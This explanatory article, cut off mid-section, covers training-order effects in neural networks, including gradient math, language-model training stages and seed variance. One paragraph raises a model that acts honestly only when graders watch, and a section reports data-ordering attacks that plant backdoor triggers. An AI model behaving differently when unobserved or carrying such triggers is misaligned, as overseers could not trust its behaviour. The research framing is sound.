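# Curriculum learning and training-order effects in supervised and language-model training

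## What training order is and how its effects are measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts those numbers on a few examples at a time until the function's outputs come close to what its developers want. Training order is the sequence in which a network receives a fixed set of examples. It covers both the order of individual examples, such as photographs or pages of text, and the order of whole datasets. Developers usually shuffle the examples, and this random order is the baseline for every other order.

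The main alternatives sort the examples by difficulty. An order that puts easier examples first is called a curriculum, by analogy with schools. Research on curricula goes back at least to the early 1990s, and its results conflict. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, knew of no ordering method that consistently improved results across settings, although the developers of large text models such as GPT-3 were already routinely sampling their data sources unevenly. The results conflict partly because researchers measure different outcomes and partly because their comparisons change more than the order.

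### Steps, batches and epochs

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the network currently is. A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 99%, the loss is about 0.01; if it gave 1%, the loss is about 4.6.

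The training program draws a small group of examples, the batch, and computes the gradient of the loss on it, which is the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest. Then it moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. That is one gradient step. In its simplest form, stochastic gradient descent, the rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ(θₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights after t steps, gₜ for the average gradient over the current batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The program computes each gradient at the weights that all the earlier batches have produced, so the same batch can push the network in a different direction at step 100 than at step 100,000. Most large models train with a more elaborate optimizer, such as AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients.

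An epoch is one complete pass through the dataset. Image classifiers usually train for many epochs. In Wu and colleagues' standard setting, a network trained for 35,200 steps on batches of 128 small photographs, or 100 epochs, so every photograph appeared both early and late in training regardless of the order within an epoch. Language models mostly train for a single epoch, because fresh text is plentiful and models learn more from it than from repeated text. In single-pass pretraining, each sample appears only once, so order seems to matter more.

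A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the shuffle order. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a run, and it lets researchers see when an ability appeared. *How2Everything* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of how-to procedures from the web, gives scores for checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. The model scored 0.06 at step 20,000 and 1.59 at the end of pretraining, almost 1.9 million steps later. The short stage that followed raised the score to its highest value, 6.39, and it was 5.96 after the last stages.

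### The stages of a language-model pipeline

Developers today train a language model in stages, each with its own data, but few publish the details. The Allen Institute does, and its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The stages below produce the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it answers.

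| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematical text | 5.93 trillion tokens (the 32B model stopped at 5.5 trillion) |
| Midtraining | Filtered web pages and PDFs, with much added mathematics, code, question answering, instructions and worked reasoning | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, with a majority of midtraining data | 50 billion tokens (7B) or 100 billion (32B) |
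| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with complete answers to imitate | About 2.3 million examples, two epochs |
| Preference optimization | Pairs of a better and a worse answer to one prompt | 200,000 prompts, one epoch |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts whose answers a program or a second model scores | About 105,000 prompts |

Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches the model to predict text from a large corpus. One step for the 7B model covers about 4.2 million tokens, and the full pass takes about 1.4 million steps. The model goes through the prepared mix once, but documents can repeat within the mix, because the team allowed the highest-rated web text in each topic to appear up to seven times. They discarded the lowest-rated 40%. Midtraining continues text prediction on a much smaller, selected set of documents. The last three rows of the table list the stages of post-training, which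 turns the base model into an assistant.

Ettinger and colleagues call this sequence a "data curriculum", but it does not run from easy to hard. They put mathematics, code and reasoning data late because post-training builds on those abilities. Laboratories make different judgments about the order of stages. The context length was extended before midtraining for Llama 3.1, after midtraining for Qwen, and after supervised fine-tuning for GLM 4.5.

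The 32B model's average score on a set of mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.4 after pretraining to 69.7 after midtraining, then fell to 61.4 after the long-context extension. This drop is an example of forgetting, which is a decline in performance on earlier-learned material after training on something else. It occurred despite the team's use of replay, which means mixing earlier data into later training. About two thirds of the extension's tokens came from the midtraining mix, to protect the older abilities. The model's code average did not change. Forgetting here means only a lower score, and further tests are needed to tell whether the knowledge is gone or is still stored but no longer comes out. The new data may not be the only cause of the drop, since the team also changed how the model encodes the positions of words.

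### Four things that order can change

Claims that one order "works better" than another can refer to at least four different outcomes.

Training speed is the number of steps a network needs to reach a given loss or accuracy. Wu and colleagues found no significant gain from showing easy examples first when their image classifiers had the standard training time. When they cut training to 1,760 or 352 steps, the easy-first order beat random shuffling. A faster start is useful when the training budget is tight, but it does not by itself produce a different final network.

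Stability is how steadily training proceeds. One measure is the gradient noise scale, which for a given point in training is

B = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

where G is the true gradient over all the data, Σ is the covariance of the estimates that individual batches give, and tr(Σ) adds up their variance across all the weights. When B is large, batches disagree a good deal about which way to go. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, measured it in small language models that they trained on the same text in four orders: at random, and sorted by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. In models of 14 to 70 million parameters, random shuffling tended to give noisier gradients than the sorted orders. At 160 to 410 million the gap was smaller and less consistent.

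Final loss is the loss at the end of a fixed training budget, so it depends on the budget chosen. In Elgaar and Amiri's experiments, different orderings gave similar losses after 10 to 60 billion tokens. As training continued toward 300 billion, the smaller models' loss under random shuffling stopped falling and began to rise. If they had stopped at the shorter budget, they would have found that order made little difference.

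The remaining outcome is out-of-distribution behavior, meaning what a model does on inputs unlike those it trained on. Two models with the same final loss can still differ here, because the loss is an average over text like the training text. Suppose that some kind of input accounts for one token in 100,000, and that one model gives the correct token there about seven times the probability that the other does. The loss on those tokens then differs by about 2, but the average loss differs by only 0.00002, which is far too small for a developer to notice. The average does not measure behavior at all on inputs that are absent from the evaluation text.

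Grammar tests show a mild version of the same effect. In Elgaar and Amiri's runs, ordering by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of English question by about 9 percentage points on average, while ordering by word frequency lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers ("at least", "at most") by about 14 points. Most other tests showed little change. Because the test sentences are ordinary English and the models did not all have equal loss, these results do not fully demonstrate the effect, but they do show that an average can hide large differences in particular skills.

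Researchers who study how training selects a model's goals also care about order because it may affect out-of-distribution behavior. They study dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests or favoring one motive over another. Several dispositions can produce identical behavior on every training example. For example, a model that gives honest answers because it favors honesty would earn the same training scores as one that does so because graders reward honesty, but the two might behave differently when no grader is checking. Training is path-dependent if the same data and objective can produce different final models depending on the course training takes. In that case, a developer might be able to determine the model's final disposition by instilling the right one early. If later training overwrites the effects of earlier training, this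 early effort would make little difference.

### What a clean comparison needs

To measure the effect of training order, a researcher should change only the order. The runs being compared need the same examples, number of tokens and optimizer settings, including the learning-rate schedule, and the researcher should repeat each order with several random seeds.

Elgaar and Amiri come close to this standard. They cut The Pile, a text collection, into samples of 2,048 tokens and sorted the same samples in different ways, using the same hyperparameters and budget each time. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that instead keeps the order and changes the content. Its midtraining run for OLMo 2 1B starts from the released checkpoint, including the optimizer's stored averages, and follows the published configuration and its seed-42 data order. At every position,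 the program reads either the original chunk of text or a substitute for it. The resulting model and its control then go through post-training with the same settings.

Experiments on order often fail to isolate its effect, most often because the data mix also changes. Olmo 3's midtraining raised the 32B model's mathematics average by about 21 points, but this is almost no evidence about order, because the midtraining documents differ from the pretraining documents and the learning rate falls to zero over the stage. A test of order would scatter the same 100 billion tokens through pretraining and compare the results. Even when the total data is fixed, reordering it can change the mix at each point in training. When Elgaar and Amiri sorted by word frequency, programming sites such as GitHub and Stack Exchange moved toward the beginning, medical abstracts toward the middle and general web pages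 toward the end. The order as a whole still caused any differences that followed, but those runs can't separate the effect of word difficulty from the effect of the sequence of sources.

A training set that grows over time is a subtler confound. Many curricula start with a fraction of the data, such as the easiest fifth, and add more as training proceeds. This changes the order of examples, but it also makes the network repeat a small set many times before training on the rest. Wu and colleagues separated the two effects with a control that grew the training set on the same schedule but added examples in random order. The control performed as well as or better than the easy-first and hard-first orders, so they attributed the small benefits they saw in standard training to the growing set.

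Chance also affects measured results. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining for the 32B model twice, with the same data but different data-order seeds. One run scored 66.8 in mathematics and 38.4 in code, and the other scored 65.4 and 39.3. The 69.7 given above is the score of a model made by averaging the two runs' weights. Neither run's data order was better overall, but if one had been a curriculum, a single run of each could easily have been mistaken for evidence for or against it. Repeating runs takes a lot of compute for large models. Pretraining the 32B model took about 44 days on as many as 1,024 processors, and Elgaar and Amiri had enough compute to run three seeds only for their two smallest models, with 14 and 31 million parameters.

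Repeated runs do not help much if the researcher then picks the best result from many schedules. Wu and colleagues tried 180 schedules for each order, with three seeds per schedule, so some were bound to look good by luck. For a fair comparison, they also trained 540 ordinary networks, sorted them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group average as the baseline. None of the orders gave a statistically significant improvement over this baseline in standard training.

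## Why the order of gradient steps changes the result

Each gradient depends on the current weights, so a step on batch A slightly changes the gradient for batch B. If the order is swapped, the step on B changes the gradient for A instead, and the network ends up with slightly different weights. For plain stochastic gradient descent, a short calculation gives the size of the difference.

### Two steps in either order

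Let θ₀ be the starting weights, η the learning rate, and g_A the gradient of the loss on batch A at θ₀, with one number per weight. Let H_A be the curvature matrix, or Hessian, of that loss. Multiplying H_A by a small change in the weights gives the resulting change in A's gradient. The symbols g_B and H_B mean the same for batch B.

A step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A. This changes B's gradient from g_B to about g_B − ηH_B g_A, and the second step uses the changed gradient:

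θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − η(g_B − ηH_B g_A) = θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

Stepping on B first gives the same expression with the letters exchanged:

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

The parts containing only η are identical, because both orders add up the same two gradients. Subtracting leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

If the losses are smooth near θ₀, the remainder is of order η³. The product H_B g_A measures how much a step on A changes B's gradient, and H_A g_B measures the reverse. If the two batches' losses depend on separate weights, both products are zero and the order makes no difference.

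A developer usually cares more about the loss on some target data E than about the weights. Multiplying the difference in weights between the two orders by E's gradient g_E gives the approximate gap in target loss, and the sign of that gap predicts which order is better. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, tested this prediction on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, by training part of its last layer on pairs of datasets in both orders. The prediction was correct in 93.0% of 1,020 trials with one plain gradient step per dataset, 81.5% with 20 steps and 65.3% with 50, where guessing would give 50%. Sweeney computed the prediction only once, at the starting weights, so it becomes less accurate as training moves the weights away from that point.

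*Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) had earlier used the same term to check an existing training schedule. If the schedule mixes two datasets while the term is not zero, some small reordering at that point would improve the result. The test does not find the best schedule.

### A one-parameter example

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and the loss on each of two datasets is ½(θ − c)², with c = 0 for dataset A and c = 1 for dataset B. The gradient is θ − c and the curvature is 1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each step moves θ a tenth of the remaining distance to c.

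The weight starts at 0.5, the best compromise between the two datasets. A step on A moves it to 0.45, and a step on B then moves it to 0.505. In the reverse order, it moves to 0.55 and then to 0.495. The final weights differ by 0.01, which is what the formula gives for g_A = 0.5 and g_B = −0.5.

Ten steps on one dataset leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the distance to its target. Taking ten steps on A and then ten on B moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.17 and then to 0.71. The reverse order ends at 0.29. This is a simple case of a recency effect, in which data seen late influences the model more than the same data seen early. If the twenty steps alternate between A and B instead, the weight ends at about 0.52 when A goes first and 0.48 when B does.

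The result depends heavily on curvature. If the loss is ½ · 0.01 · (θ − c)², the curvature is 0.01, and each step at a learning rate of 0.1 removes only a thousandth of the remaining distance to c. Ten steps remove about 1%. Halving the distance takes nearly 700 steps, compared with about seven at curvature 1.

A direction with little curvature is called flat. Suppose that dataset A has curvature 1 and pulls the weight to 0.17, and that dataset B, which comes later, is much flatter, with curvature 0.01. Ten steps on B then move the weight only to 0.18, so A's influence remains almost intact. The reverse order also ends near 0.18. The influence of early data can therefore last because the later data barely moves the weight, rather than because the early data came first.

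### Carrying an early effect to the end of training

In the example, each later step multiplies any earlier change to the weight by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature. The table gives the fraction of an early change that remains at a learning rate of η = 0.1.

| Curvature h | After 10 later steps | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
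| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| −0.01 | 101% | 111% | 272% |

With many weights, the factor becomes the matrix I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Suppose that a program removes one training example from step s and then continues with the same batches until the last step, n. The loss on a test example v changes by approximately

ηₛ gᵥᵀ (I − ηₙHₙ) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) gₛ

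On the right, gₛ is the removed example's gradient at step s. Each bracket shows how one later step shrinks, preserves or enlarges the resulting shift in the weights. On the left, gᵥ is the gradient of the test loss at the end of training, and the superscript T means the two vectors are multiplied to give a single number.

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) measured how small shifts in a network's initial weights affect its final weights. The network had 4,810 parameters and learned to classify small images of handwritten digits. Training left shifts almost unchanged along about 3,000 directions in weight space, shrank them along about 750, and magnified them along about 500. Shifts in the unchanged directions had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary test digits, but they changed predictions for digits with inverted colors and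 for random noise. In this tiny network, early differences therefore survived mostly in directions that had little effect on predictions for data like the training data. However, the researchers added the shifts by hand, and early training on data similar to the later data would hardly move the weights in those directions.

A language model's full matrices are too large to store because they have one row and one column for every parameter. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, made the calculation feasible with two approximations. They replaced each curvature matrix with a sum of products of the gradients in the batch (the generalized Gauss-Newton approximation), and they compressed the gradients by random projection. An early example's influence is then its own gradient minus a correction for every later example, and the correction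 is larger when the two gradients are similar. The program works backward from the last step because the corrections use values computed for later steps.

A training example's influence on the final model depends on what comes after it. An early document about quantum computing has less effect if many similar documents come later, because they would have taught the same thing. A low influence score therefore doesn't mean the model forgot the document. Wang and colleagues removed individual examples from a small digit classifier's training data, retrained the network with everything else unchanged, and found that their influence estimates ranked the true effects well.

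They then measured the influence of training data on the final Pythia-410M, a small open language model, using 1% of The Pile. Influence was very high for a brief period at the start, when gradients are large and the loss falls quickly. It then stayed low for a long stretch before gradually rising. To check this pattern, the team chose batches whose gradients agreed with those of validation text, but only during some parts of training. Choosing batches in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as choosing them throughout. Choosing them only in the opening period, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the benefit.

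The formula assumes plain gradient descent, which Wang and colleagues used as a stand-in for Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. Their curve also averages over many examples. Hoogland (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or change sign as a model passes from one stage of learning to the next, so an example that helps at one stage may hurt at another.

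### Optimizers with memory

The two-step formula holds for an optimizer that uses each gradient once and discards it. Momentum keeps a running average of gradients, called a buffer, and moves the weights along the average:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g, then θ ← θ − ηm

With the common setting β = 0.9, a new gradient contributes a tenth of its full push immediately and the rest over the following steps. Over two steps, the first gradient contributes 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its push and the second only 0.10. Ignoring curvature, the gap between the two orders is

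θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ −0.09η(g_A − g_B)

Swapping two consecutive steps of plain gradient descent changes the resulting weights by an amount proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, because the gradients themselves cancel when the two results are subtracted. With momentum they don't cancel, so the difference is proportional to η, which is much larger at small learning rates. AdamW also keeps a running average of gradients, and it scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.

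Sweeney (2026), in the preprint *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, works this out for longer windows. With AdamW at a typical setting, the weight on a gradient falls from 0.815 at the first of 16 steps to 0.100 at the last. To test the theory, Sweeney briefly trained a model of about a billion parameters, saved its weights and optimizer state, and replayed the same data from there in many orders and at several learning rates η. The variance of the results across orders should grow as η² if the effect of order is proportional to η, and as η⁴ if the effect is proportional to η².

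Measured as slopes on a logarithmic plot, the variance due to order scaled with the learning rate to the power 4.00 for plain gradient descent, 2.00 for momentum and 1.83 for AdamW. Halving the learning rate would cut this variance 16-fold for plain gradient descent but only about 3.6-fold for AdamW. In a broader set of runs, where the warm-up also used the different learning rates, AdamW's slope was 1.20 (uncertainty interval 0.80 to 1.56). It rose to 1.86 once Sweeney corrected for how the warm-up had changed the gradients. The slopes show how the variance scales, but measuring its size in practice requires experiments with many shuffle seeds.

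Two other results support this. In Sweeney's study of dataset pairs, the prediction built for plain gradient descent was right only 57.1% of the time when training used AdamW for 20 steps per dataset. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, independently found that training had more memory of earlier steps when momentum was higher, and that this memory collapsed when they reset the optimizer's state.

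The optimizer effect is local to a short window of steps. If a run has N windows and the program reshuffles each one, their order effects point in random directions and partly cancel, so the total grows as η√N. If every window repeats the same order, the total can grow as ηN. Sweeney derives both rates under assumptions about how windows interact and does not test them over a full training run.

The second rate looks too high for plain momentum to explain. If momentum has not applied all of a gradient's update by the end of one window, it applies the rest in the next, so over a long run every gradient except the last few dozen contributes nearly its full update. An order effect that kept accumulating would have to come from curvature or from AdamW's scaling.

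### Repeated epochs and non-convex losses

Repeating the data reduces order effects only if the order changes or the steps become small. In the one-weight example, if the epoch of ten steps on A and then ten on B is repeated indefinitely, the weight settles at 0.74 at the end of each epoch. With the reverse order, it settles at 0.26. Reshuffling every epoch makes the pulls toward 0 and 1 cancel on average, although the order of the last epoch still affects the final weight. Reducing the learning rate shrinks this effect. At η = 0.01, the two fixed orders settle at about 0.525 and 0.475.

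When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, an older language model, for three epochs, an early example gained influence in the later epochs. Their test passage was identical to one of the training passages. After the first epoch, a different training passage, about the history of war, had the most influence on the test passage, because the identical one had come during the low-influence stretch. After the second and third epochs, the identical passage had the most influence. When a language model is pretrained for a single epoch, early examples aren't repeated, so they can't gain influence this way.

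Order does not affect the final result if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction like a bowl, and training runs until it converges, because there is only one lowest point to reach. A neural network's loss has many valleys and curves downward in some directions, so training magnifies early differences, as in the last row of the table above. Belrose and Scherlis attribute their 500 magnified directions to this negative curvature, since gradient descent with a stable step size cannot enlarge a small shift on a convex loss.

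In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how the effect of a small change to the weights depends on when in training it happens. They trained two copies of a small image classifier on identical batches but slightly changed the weights of one, in some runs in the direction of an extra training step. They then checked whether the loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, which would put the copies in different valleys of the loss. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to separate them. The same small changes made 0.5% of the way through training caused a much smaller rise in loss, and after the halfway point only very large changes had any effect.

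The early push led to a different solution, but the two copies reached similar accuracy. Their internal representations also differed, more so when the push was earlier or larger. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable during fine-tuning than networks starting from random weights, but longer pretraining did not always help. On two language tasks, versions of the language model BERT were least stable when fine-tuning began from the longest-trained checkpoint. An early batch can thus affect the final model in a way that the two-step formula does not cover, because the formula describes only small differences near one starting point.

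### Harmful orders of unaltered data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, asked how much damage someone could do by controlling only the order of the training data. For a whole epoch of plain gradient descent, the order-dependent part of the final weights is approximately

η² Σ H_j g_k, summed over every pair of batches in which k comes before j

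This is the two-step term summed over all pairs of steps. For N steps, the neglected remainder grows as N³η³, so the approximation is good only while Nη is small. The experiments used values of Nη well beyond that range.

Reordering whole batches by their estimated loss, without changing their contents, lowered test accuracy on a set of photographs in ten categories from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Putting low-loss batches first did about as much harm as putting high-loss batches first. On a harder set with 100 categories, accuracy fell from 75.6% to between 51% and 54%. A small news-text classifier lost almost no accuracy. Regrouping individual examples into different batches did much more damage, and the photograph classifiers dropped to roughly random guessing after the first epoch.

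The team also trained networks to give chosen answers when a particular trigger appeared in the input, using only genuine, correctly labeled examples. Because that method selects which examples fill a batch, it can change the data mix as well as the order. The batch-reordering results are therefore clearer evidence that order alone can change what a network learns.

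## How much random shuffling alone changes a fine-tuned model

A researcher who claims that a curriculum helps has to show a gain larger than the differences that reshuffling produces on its own.

Most measurements of those differences come from fine-tuning (continuing to train a pretrained model on a narrower task), because it takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times. Copies that differ only in their random seed usually score alike on test data that resembles the training data, but they can behave very differently on other inputs.

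### Early measurements with BERT

Researchers usually adapt BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, by adding one small layer that turns its output into a choice between labels. The new layer starts with random weights, and the whole network then trains for a few epochs. The random seed determines both the new layer's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) separated the effect of initialization from the effect of data order. For each of three small datasets, the study ran all 625 combinations of 25 initialization seeds and 25 data-order seeds. For a larger fourth dataset it used 15 of each, for 2,100 runs in total. The newly initialized layer held only 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters. The table gives the standard deviation of the validation score, on each task's own scale.

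| Task | Training examples | All runs | Initialization fixed, order varies | Order fixed, initialization varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 3,700 | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,500 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 8,600 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| SST (positive or negative film reviews) | 67,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |

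Holding either the initialization or the data order fixed did not shrink the spread between runs much. Most of the variation must therefore have come from particular pairings of the two, or from other randomness within each run, rather than from shuffles that were good regardless of initialization.

Dodge and colleagues concluded that some data orders were consistently better, because the best and worst orders differed significantly on every dataset. However, they picked those two orders for being the extremes and then tested them, and the extremes of any 25 samples will differ somewhat. A crude correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of possible pairs, which is 300 for 25 seeds and 105 for 15. After that correction, the difference remains significant only on SST.

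Some runs on the three small datasets failed to learn and scored about as well as always predicting the most common label, which explains part of the large spread in scores. Repeating runs with different seeds raised the best score a lot on these datasets. The best RTE run reached 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model, so a new method could easily have looked better than BERT only because its developers tried more seeds.

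Copies with similar scores on the ordinary test set can still differ from one another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new pairs of the same kind. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs.

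They then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as word overlap. For example, "The judge saw the baker" does not imply "the baker saw the judge", although the words are the same. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Results were fairly consistent in five of the six main HANS categories, and the variation was mostly in the sixth, where word overlap leads to the wrong answer. Each seed changed both the new layer's weights and the order of the training examples, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of shuffling.

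Both studies started from a single pretrained model, whereas Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated the pretraining 25 times, with new initial weights and a new shuffle each time, for two million steps per run. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task on a standard set of language tasks. The original BERT fell within the range of the 25 models on most tasks, but it beat all of them on one paraphrase task and did worse on a reading-comprehension test. Slightly different training settings may explain part of these differences.

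Sellam and colleagues distinguish between an artifact, one particular set of trained weights, and the procedure that produced it. An experiment on one released checkpoint supports conclusions only about that artifact. When they studied gender bias in how a model links pronouns to people, they found that several pretraining runs let them measure effects that a single checkpoint might not reveal.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

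Copies of a model fine-tuned with different seeds can have similar average accuracy but answer individual items differently, even on ordinary test data. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. They measured the spread in accuracy and the share of test items on which two copies gave the same answer, averaged over all ten pairs of seeds.

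On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a spread of only 0.24 points, yet two copies disagreed on 5.2% of the questions. (Zhou and colleagues call the spread a variance, but their formula gives a standard deviation.) On WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the spread was 2.8 points and the copies disagreed on 21% of the items. Across the tasks, copies tended to agree somewhat more when the training set was larger, but the correlation was only 0.41.

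The paper reports an average accuracy of about 90% on MRPC, but also that two copies were both correct on only 52% of the items. One of these numbers must be wrong, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must both be right at least 80% of the time. The BoolQ and WiC figures are internally consistent and support the general finding, but the percentages are rough because they come from five seeds and one older model.

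### Seeds that lead to different rules

In a small enough setting, researchers can identify the rule that each copy follows. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions. They trained the models from scratch, so the seed affected the whole of training, not just a fine-tuning stage.

In the statement "The dog will chase the cats that can swim", the first auxiliary verb is also the verb of the main clause, so a rule that moves either one to the front gives the correct question, "Will the dog chase the cats that can swim?" For "The dog that can swim will bark", only the main-clause rule gives a correct question, because moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Qin and colleagues trained models on questions for which both rules work, then tested them on questions for which only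 the main-clause rule works. A model scores 100% on this test if it follows the main-clause rule and 0% if it follows the first-auxiliary rule.

Every model answered the ambiguous questions perfectly. Results on the separating test depended on the statements the models also practiced copying during training. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, as in "the dog that can swim," all 50 seeds failed to learn the main-clause rule. When all of them had one, most seeds learned the rule.

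Models trained on the same mixture of the two kinds of data learned different rules with different seeds. Runs that settled ended near 0% or near 100% on the separating test. In other runs, the score kept swinging up and down while the training loss stayed smooth. Stopping one of these runs a few thousand steps earlier could have reversed the result.

Qin and colleagues found that the number of distinct sentence structures among the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than 5, models memorized the structures and did not apply a rule to new ones. With at least 50, they reliably learned the main-clause rule. Between about 5 and 20, training was unstable and seeds gave inconsistent results. The size of the seed effect therefore depends partly on the dataset, so a measurement from one dataset doesn't carry over to another. It is unknown how far this pattern holds in large models with ordinary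 text.

### Testing whether two runs reach the same region

Two runs with different shuffles always end with different weights. A more useful comparison is whether they end in the same valley of the loss, so that their differences are only small variations on one solution. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, designed the straight-line test that Kwok and colleagues later used:

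1. Train one network for k steps and save its weights.
2. Make two copies and train both to the end with different shuffles, which gives final weights W₁ and W₂.
3. Blend the two sets of weights, W_α = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for 30 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1, and measure the error of each blended network.
4. Subtract the average error of the two trained copies from the highest error along the line. The result is the error barrier:

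barrier = max_α E(W_α) − ½(E(W₁) + E(W₂))

Suppose both copies get 8% of test images wrong. If the worst blend gets 8.5% wrong, the barrier is 0.5 points, and the two copies lie in one connected region of low error. If the blends halfway between them do no better than guessing, a region of high error separates the two solutions. Frankle and colleagues treated a barrier below 2 points as zero and called the two copies linearly mode connected. Their runs also differed in the random distortions applied to images, so shuffling was not the only source of noise.

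The researchers varied k to find when in training the runs stop diverging in this sense. When they split the copies at the very start, every network except the smallest had a large barrier, and the blends did no better than guessing. The barrier disappeared after a short period of shared training. For ResNet-20, a classifier of small photographs with about 270,000 parameters, this period was 2,000 steps, or 3% of training. A larger network trained on the same photographs needed 1.5%. Two other networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger set of photographs, needed 16% and 20%.

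A later split also leaves the copies less time to move apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues reset the learning-rate schedule at every split and trained the copies for the full number of steps afterward. The results for the two networks trained on small photographs were the same. Shuffles after the early period still change the weights and can change individual answers, but they no longer move the network into a separate loss valley.

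In image classification, fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model end up connected, as might be expected after their long period of shared training. But Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found large barriers between some pairs of fine-tuned text models, although the models started from the same pretrained weights and had similar test scores. They examined the MNLI copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had trained, along with copies fine-tuned on paraphrase and grammar tasks.

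Juneja and colleagues measured the highest loss barrier on any stretch of the line between two models and clustered the copies by that distance. The copies formed two groups, each connected internally and separated from the other by a barrier. Although the distance was computed only from loss on ordinary MNLI pairs, group membership predicted performance on HANS. Models in the larger group were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller group tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words and so failed when subjects and objects were swapped. On the paraphrase task, group membership also predicted whether a model could handle scrambled word order.

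Longer training did not generally merge the groups. On the paraphrase task, models near the boundary sometimes drifted toward the group that generalized better, but models near the center of either group moved closer to that center. A seed can thus lead a model into the wrong group early in fine-tuning, and more training on the same data may not move it out. The evidence comes from a few BERT classifiers, and the grammar task had very few outliers. The two MNLI groups also differed somewhat in ordinary test accuracy, so the separation isn't limited to unusual inputs.

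### A study of 278 pretraining runs

The fine-tuning studies hold the pretrained model fixed, and the MultiBERTs vary it without showing why one pretraining run does better than another. Yang and Park (2026) studied this question in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using a synthetic world in which the right answer is known. The world contains 5,175 cities with real coordinates, but the text identifies each city only by number. The model pretrains on statements about seven geometric relations, such as the distance between two cities, and must infer the map from them. Yang and Park pretrained a small transformer for 656,000 steps with 278 seeds, each setting both the initial weights and the data order.

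They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, which was to find the signed angle between the line joining the first two of four given cities and the line joining the last two. The cities in each training question were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, while the test mixed cities from both groups. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle, and each run's score was its best test accuracy at any point during fine-tuning.

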